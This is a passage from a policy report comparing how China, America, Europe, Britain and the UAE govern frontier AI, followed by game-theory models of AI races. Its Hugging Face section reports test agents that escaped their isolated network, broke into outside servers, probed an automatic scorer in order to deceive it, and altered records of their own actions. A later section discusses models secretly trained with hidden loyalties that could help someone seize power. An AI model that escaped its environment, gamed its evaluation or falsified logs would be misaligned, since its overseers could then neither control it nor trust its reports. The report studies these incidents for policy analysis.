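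### Do Chinese rules serve political control?

*Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026) argues that the Communist Party treats Chinese AI systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. Although this claim is more about the systems than the regulations, the regulations provide some of the best evidence for it. Before the public can use a chatbot, the company must show how the chatbot handles subversion, but it does not have to show that it can shut the model down. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the security of the political regime among six main risks from AI (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

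Chinese bodies have also taken steps that political control does not explain. Censorship does not require TC260's description of models that deceive their evaluators, or a mandatory standard on stopping agents. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Tse says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

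There is also a technical reason why China has strict rules on content but only soft guidance on loss of control. An official can check whether an answer insults the Party, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a model will stay under control. European lawmakers faced the same difficulty and left most of the details to a code of practice, but they gave their regulator legal powers over loss of control, which China has so far not done.

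Attitudes inside Chinese laboratories may matter as much as official texts. Some engineers there told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that an existential threat seemed distant while their models still trailed American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. If she is right, concern in China should grow as its models improve.

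### Voluntary federal rules and binding state laws in America

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order sets no minimum period, and section 3(c) prevents officials from reading this part as authority for a compulsory licence. The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design the scheme, but developers don't have to take part.

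In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the order and the national security memorandum of the same week as more cautious than Trump's earlier hands-off policy. He attributes the change partly to models that got round their developers' restrictions and partly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. The memorandum has more practical force than the order because the government is a large customer. It requires rigorous testing of AI for national security use and lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy.

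That power can also weaken a company's own safety limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely shut it out of federal contracts. The dispute went to court.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still matter a good deal if they can see unreleased models and publish what they find. If each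 company chooses its own auditor and keeps the report private, foreign governments will learn almost nothing from the audit.

Voluntary promises sometimes acquire legal force. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) warns developers that the June scheme could become a standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a responsible company. A developer that skipped the government's tests might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

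The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. The law also covers internal use, including the danger that a model will evade oversight inside the company, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that danger.

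California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape like the one in July, which began in a hacking test and injured nobody, might not qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law does not let the state halt a model.

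New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Trump has tried to discourage such laws. His executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court and tied some federal funding to the absence of "onerous" state rules, according to McDermott. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

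### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

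Europe's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one. A 140-megawatt site of the kind described earlier could train a model past the European threshold in about three days and past the Californian one in about a month.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. It lists four risks that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security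 chapter.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can order a developer to add safeguards, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

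These powers are limited against a secret programme because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for defence or national security. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to a foreign laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use.

### Britain and the UAE

Britain relies on UK AISI, which tests models before release if their developers agree. The institute can study loss of control directly, but it has no power to stop a release. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

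The UAE published an AI charter in 2024 with principles on safety, privacy and human oversight, but the charter sets no tests or penalties. The country's cybercrime law restricts online content, including false news, whether a person or an AI writes it. Because the state backs the main developers, officials in Abu Dhabi could probably stop a project at the Technology Innovation Institute or the AI company G42 faster than the European Commission could complete an investigation. They would not need to publish a reason, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was a factor.

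### What companies promise

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Z.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, as well as the leading American laboratories. The companies made a non-binding promise to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

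Most companies put such promises into a safety framework, which links dangerous abilities to safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model with "High" ability in a field such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. This goes further than most national laws, but the company measures its own models and can rewrite the framework. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

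Chinese companies have published less. According to Mint, Tang Jie has promised that Z.ai will invest in "extreme safety governance", including spending billions of dollars to understand how models reach their decisions. Z.ai's latest fundraising leaves at most $2 billion after planned spending on models and training, so keeping the promise would use all of that unless the money came from elsewhere.

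### What the transparency and safety scores measure

Two indexes compare companies' practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. If a company would not supply a report, the researchers compiled one from public sources.

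The companies' average transparency score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, France's Mistral 18 and xAI 14. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26, were more open than some of these Western rivals. The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since changed many of the questions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive.

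The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Alibaba a D-. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D. On a scale where an A is worth 4, xAI scored 1.17 and Z.ai 1.12, a difference too small to mean much. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than humans.

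Both indexes largely measure disclosure. A laboratory would score badly if it kept its excellent security secret, and could score quite well if it published a well-written framework that its staff ignored. IBM's score of 95 shows that it explains its models thoroughly, but doesn't show that they are the safest. OpenAI ranked second in the safety index about seven months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

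The method may also be unfair to Chinese companies. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that voluntary disclosure is less common in Chinese business culture, and that companies may depend less on self-regulation where the state already regulates them. A company earns no credit for a security assessment it files with the CAC unless the assessment is public, though without access outsiders also cannot check whether it deserves credit.

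## Does a country's political system affect how safe its AGI would be?

A country's political system probably affects how soon the public learns of an AI accident more than whether the accident happens, although nobody has measured either effect. If AGI works as its builders intend, the danger comes from whoever gives it orders. An AGI that always obeys could be safe for its owner and disastrous for everyone else, so a political system's effect on accidents should be assessed separately from its effect on who controls the AGI.

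### Do open societies have fewer accidents?

A country's political system may affect how safe its AGI would be because it affects how easily people can report faults. In a democracy, an engineer who notices a fault can tell a regulator, a journalist or a court, and managers who expect this have a reason to fix the fault first. In a dictatorship, an engineer who does this risks prison, and officials have a motive to report only good news to their superiors. But a company in a democracy can keep its research secret, and may dismiss or sue employees who talk.

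Research on natural disasters gives some support to the claim that democracies would build safer AGI. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies also had fewer deaths. The study covers how well countries cope with events like earthquakes and floods, so it doesn't show how often their own technology fails. Democracies also tend to have more honest officials, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of elections or a free press.

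During the COVID-19 pandemic, autocracies tended to report fewer deaths per person than democracies did. In *Does 'data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (2022), Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper compared the official figures with estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number for the period. On average, the gap between the two was larger in autocracies. This suggests that some had hidden deaths, although a country with poor records may also undercount by accident. Any comparison of AI accidents has the same problem, because a country that reports honestly will look worse than one that doesn't.

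Some of the best evidence on industrial accidents comes from China. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that workers at companies with politically connected executives died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The difference was smaller in provinces where safety officials had to meet targets to be promoted. In a later study, they examined "death ceilings", the limits on accidental deaths that Beijing began to set for each province in 2004. Officials whose province exceeded its ceiling were less likely to be promoted. Reported deaths were just below the ceiling suspiciously often, but they fell more in provinces that gave city officials the same incentives.

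These studies do not include a democracy for comparison, so they cannot show that elections would have saved lives. They suggest that a one-party state can make industry safer but will struggle to tell real improvements from invented ones without independent reporters.

There have been too few nuclear accidents to compare political systems statistically. Of the five best known, two happened in the Soviet Union and one each in Britain, the United States and Japan. After the British accident, a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report, and the public did not see it for 30 years.

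### Chernobyl

The reactors at Chernobyl had two dangerous features. At low power, steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction instead of slowing it. The control rods, meant to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting them from their highest position briefly raised the power at the bottom of the core. Soviet specialists had seen warning signs in an accident near Leningrad in 1975, and tests in Lithuania revealed the rod effect in 1983. The specialists did not correct the design, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

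On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl ran a test at very low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency button, the entering rods probably caused or worsened the surge that destroyed the reactor. Officials waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the nearest town. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Many children went on drinking contaminated milk, the main cause of the thyroid cancers that followed.

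An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency at first accepted the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 it put much more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to pass on known lessons.

Secrecy explains the operators' ignorance and the late evacuation better than it explains the flawed design. American companies also failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to alert other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where much the same sequence led to a partial meltdown in March 1979. Openness made more difference after the accident, when a presidential commission published its findings within seven months and the industry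 set up a body to share lessons between plants.

### What a one-party state can do

China's government can stop a company quickly. In November 2020 it halted what would have been the largest share sale ever, by the finance company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed much of a large industry within months. No American president could lawfully do this to an AI laboratory so fast. But democracies can also act firmly after an accident. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima disaster.

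The Chinese Communist Party also has a strong interest in controlling AI, because it does not tolerate independent centres of power, and an AI system that ignored its orders would be one. But the Party can only act on dangers it hears about. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to prevent the Chernobyl disaster and still failed to. Chinese officials have punished people for raising alarms. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be a new coronavirus.

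### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI accident so far happened in a democracy. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to an isolated network. The agents turned a software storage tool into a message board and used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, and the agents later ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

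The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' role on 20 July and published it a day later.

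The public therefore first heard of the attack from its victim. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that state reporting laws covered the attack. According to Mission Local, a Californian official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold".

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it, and that they altered records of their own actions. OpenAI (2026) had first announced that its models were trying to get the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. Hiding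 the answers better would therefore not have helped to prevent the attack.

But OpenAI limited the investigation. Mission Local reported that the researchers could examine only 18 days, ending on 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report is therefore strong evidence about the agents, but much weaker on the company itself.

More information came out because people outside OpenAI kept asking. In early September, researchers and Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site. OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company said it had considered the case similar to others it had already described, in a statement printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It then began to publish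 incidents under a voluntary scheme, starting with six on 17 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. These figures count losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. The Associated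 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and pointed to its published reports.

| What happened | When OpenAI knew | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet without permission | By late May | OpenAI's own accounts in August |
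| Staff let the test continue after an alert | 27 June | OpenAI's report of 26 August |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Agents took over a German wiki | Weeks before September | Researchers and Reuters in early September |
| More than 80 losses of control during testing (alleged) | Unclear | California's lawsuit of 16 November |

This record supports the claim that open societies are better at exposing accidents, but it counts against the broader idea that democracy prevents them. Reporters, researchers and a state prosecutor each revealed something that OpenAI had not volunteered. Chinese journalists and prosecutors answer to the Party and could not have pursued a company this way if the Party objected.

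Openness worked best where the harm reached outsiders. On 19 July OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. The public knows this only because OpenAI published it. A laboratory could have a far more dangerous accident on its own computers without outsiders noticing.

The case is also not evidence that Chinese laboratories are safer or more dangerous than American ones. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins after OpenAI did. If Chinese companies have disclosed fewer, it may be because their models are less capable, because they test them differently, or because they are hiding accidents. To compare the two countries, a researcher would need the number of incidents per hour of testing, counted the same way in both, and no such figures exist.

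### Who would command a system that worked?

Dictators depend on soldiers and police to obey them, officials to run the country, and insiders not to overthrow them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 (68 per cent), and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

AGI could weaken all these checks. It could read every message, identify plotters, and do the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order. It could also carry out a dead ruler's instructions, so the regime might survive the kind of succession crisis that has ended many others. There is some evidence that much simpler AI already helps rulers keep power. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after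 unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. But a fall in local protests does not show that AI could make a regime permanent, and surveillance does not stop a coup by the people who run it.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, responded to this danger in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei's company would profit from restrictions on Chinese rivals, but that does not make his argument wrong.

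Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody yet knows how to control AGI. If that remains true, it hardly matters which country builds it first, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Tegmark thought that the US and Chinese governments would each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building something uncontrollable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University disputed a different assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China was racing for dominance through AGI and warned that claims of a race could lead to a real one.

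The disagreement between Amodei and Tegmark is mostly about timing. A democratic lead is valuable if engineers learn to control AGI before anyone builds it, because the main danger is then who owns it. Otherwise, the lead is worth very little. Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection matters in both cases, because a lead is less urgent if China is not racing. But the objection concerns China's present intentions, which could change. Amodei's plan also requires the leading coalition to give up some of its power later, and he proposes no way to enforce this.

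### Chinese replies

Chinese officials reject the premise that democracies should lead. In its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. A 2021 State Council white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, also describes China itself as a democracy and says that its own people, not foreigners, should judge it. Few political scientists outside the country accept this description, because China has no competitive national elections.

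Chinese state media question the motives of Americans who warn about Chinese AI. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) cites a Wired investigation into an American group, backed by technology investors, that offered influencers about $5,000 per video to present China's progress as a threat. The article treats such "threat inflation" as a way to win export controls and lighter regulation, and as an obstacle to cooperation on AI risks. Its criticism of the lobbying is fair, and some Americans share it. But the article does not discuss who would command a Chinese AGI or what could stop that person from misusing it.

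### A small group in any country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. It describes three ways AI would make this easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train a model to serve one person while appearing neutral, and that model might pass on its loyalty when it helps build its successors. A few people could keep the best systems for planning and hacking to themselves.

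A leader who could replace soldiers with obedient machines would no longer have to fear that troops might hold back. When South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly or avoided using force, and lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within hours. Obedient machines might have kept the lawmakers out. Yoon was elected, so democracies can face this risk too.

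Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. These measures do not depend on the country's constitution. The scenario of an AI-assisted coup is speculative, since no one has attempted one with such systems. It also depends on AI being able to do most of the work of an army or a ministry.

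A national AGI project would worsen the problem by putting the best models under one chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests how the United States could limit that command. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for a model. Staff could object through a protected channel that had to resolve their complaints, and a representative would keep them anonymous. The project would also prepare for its own leaders trying to seize power. The board could probably stop a reckless training run, but it would have more trouble restraining a president who already controlled a finished model and ignored its vote.

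### Which institutions matter?

| Institution | What it helps to prevent | What can be missing in a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Incident disclosure | Repeated accidents | A duty to report an accident before anybody is hurt |
| Independent testing and investigation | Misleading accounts by the developer | Access that the developer cannot limit |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Managers hiding known faults | Protection for staff on secret government projects |
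| Limits on command | Seizure of power by a leader or company | Any rule on who may give orders to an AGI |
| Elections and independent courts | A leader keeping power unlawfully | Enough time to act, if AI makes a coup very fast |

Disclosure is the easiest to improve. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report unexpected behaviour that reveals new dangers, even if it harms nobody and the model is unreleased. They propose regular reports for most incidents and rapid notice of the worst. They also warn that if only companies that assess their risks have to report them, some will stop assessing them. Beijing's death ceilings carry a similar risk, since officials who lose promotions over bad figures have a reason to change them.

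METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI allowed far less in August. It has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, after opposing an earlier, stricter bill.

China could introduce incident reports and technical testing without holding elections, and it already requires quick reports of serious network failures. The Party's leaders would find it harder to accept independent investigators, who might blame the Party, and harder still to accept limits on their command of an AGI. They recognise no court or parliament that can overrule them, so nobody could lawfully refuse them the use of an AGI. In the United States, Congress and the courts could refuse a president, but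 no law yet specifies who may command an AGI or who has to agree.

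## What do unequal standards do to safety when countries compete?

Unequal safety standards can do harm in three ways. A developer with a less careful rival may cut its own precautions to keep up, a company may move its training or releases to a country with weaker rules, and a poorly safeguarded model from one country can harm people in any other. Harm across borders has already happened on a small scale. Theory and a few company statements partly support the concern that developers will cut precautions in response to rivals, but there is hardly any evidence that AI developers have moved to escape safety laws.

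### Why a careful developer might become less careful

Two leading companies have said that competitors could affect their precautions. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 no longer commits the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Neither company limits this to domestic competitors, so weak rules in one country could lower precautions in another.

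These statements do not show how strong the pressure is. Researchers have mostly studied its strength with game theory, which works out what each player would do in response to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race.

Each team in the model has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

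Suppose there are two teams, with capabilities of 1.3 and 1.0, and both know this. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has to go just below s − 0.3 to win. Winning is then worth s − 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore undercuts the leader whenever s is above 0.3/e. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety to that level:

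leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Lowering enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. These percentages depend on the model's arbitrary units, so they are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The two philosophers doubt that the AGI race is one. They argue that racing adds to dangers that the racing country also faces and makes its rival more likely to race too, so a country could have selfish reasons to hold back.

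### A strict law on one side only

Armstrong and his co-authors let every team choose its own safety level. They did not consider unequal laws, but the same reasoning can apply to them. The table adds a legal minimum safety level to the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1.

| Legal minimum | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | Leader | 70 per cent |
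| 0.5 for the leader only | 0.5 | Just under 0.2 | Laggard | 80 per cent |
| 1 for the leader only | 1 | Just under 0.7 | Laggard | 30 per cent |
| 0.5 for the laggard only | 0.8 | 0.5 | Leader | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 for both | 0.8 | 0.5 | Leader | 20 per cent |

A moderately strict safety law in the leading country gives the worst result, because it stops the leader from defending its position but leaves the laggard a reason to take large risks. A very strict law in the leading country makes the race much safer, because the laggard can then win with fairly good precautions, but few governments would knowingly accept losing. A minimum safety standard for the laggard helps most, because the leader can take more precautions than its rival and still win.

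The harm from a half-strict law depends heavily on enmity. When enmity is 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without any law, so a minimum of 0.5 for the leader alone would change nothing. The same minimum for the laggard would still help, because the leader could then raise its safety to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. Every precaution in the model also causes delay, although in practice some save time. A company that catches a fault early avoids a long repair, and one that guards its weights well is less likely to lose its lead through theft.

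Political systems could also affect how much risk each side will accept. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In its model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. The assumption draws on research into military casualties and may not apply to AI, because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to keep AI under control.

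### Can knowing more about a rival make the race worse?

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They were surprised to find that this information can increase the danger.

The case without any information is the simplest. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens in one case out of n, the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

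s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher µ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams with µ and enmity both equal to 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both 0.5.

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
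|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Monitoring a rival moves a government from the middle column of figures, where each team knows only its own capability, towards the last column, where both know everything. In the second row, this raises the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both know everything, two strong teams also take large risks if they discover that they are close in capability. In the third row, where there is less enmity, the same knowledge lowers the danger. More competitors usually increase the danger, although a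 larger field can be slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and ability matters a great deal.

Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, "lead" is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 73 per cent when m is 10. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer unless m is high. In their main example, this stops being true at about m = 6, where a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting precautions gains a team little, and two teams that discover a wide gap between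 them both have less reason to cut them.

The paper illustrates its model with arms races, and attributes a rapid American build-up to the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles. But by the paper's own figures, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 when it discovered the mistake in 1961, and over 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the discovery. The paper's example of a close, public race is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, after which the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The Sputnik example is better evidence that competitors hurry than that they neglect safety.

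### When the competitors can respond to each other

In both of these models, each team chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better, and the state that is behind may catch up in the meantime. Stafford and his co-authors found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard with almost no chance of winning waits, but one whose technology gives it a real chance gambles on deploying early if enmity is high. If it draws level, it becomes more cautious because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

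In the model, export controls that left a hostile rival hopelessly behind would reduce the danger, but controls that left it only somewhat behind could make it reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. But the players were not risking a real disaster, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

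*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical argument for monitoring. It models two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below their maximum. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced AI gets ahead of that research. Each company can promise to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if the other breaks the promise. But each sees the other's progress only after a delay, which gives a cheat time to build a lead. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development and the delay is six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed.

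Fudenberg and Koh found that shortening the delay before companies see each other's actions matters most when the danger is moderate. If the companies think the danger is low, they race no matter how well they can see each other. If it is high enough, they can hold back despite long delays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether a big enough danger will restrain everybody. In a race with a single winner, a developer that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so waiting protects it less.

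| Model | Main assumptions | Effect of knowing more about a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One choice, and the best score always wins | Can raise or lower the danger, depending largely on enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | One choice, and luck can decide the winner | Lowers the danger unless small leads are decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | Repeated choices, and both sides know who is ahead | Not tested, but a capable laggard is dangerous |
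| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies can answer each other's moves | Earlier knowledge makes restraint easier |

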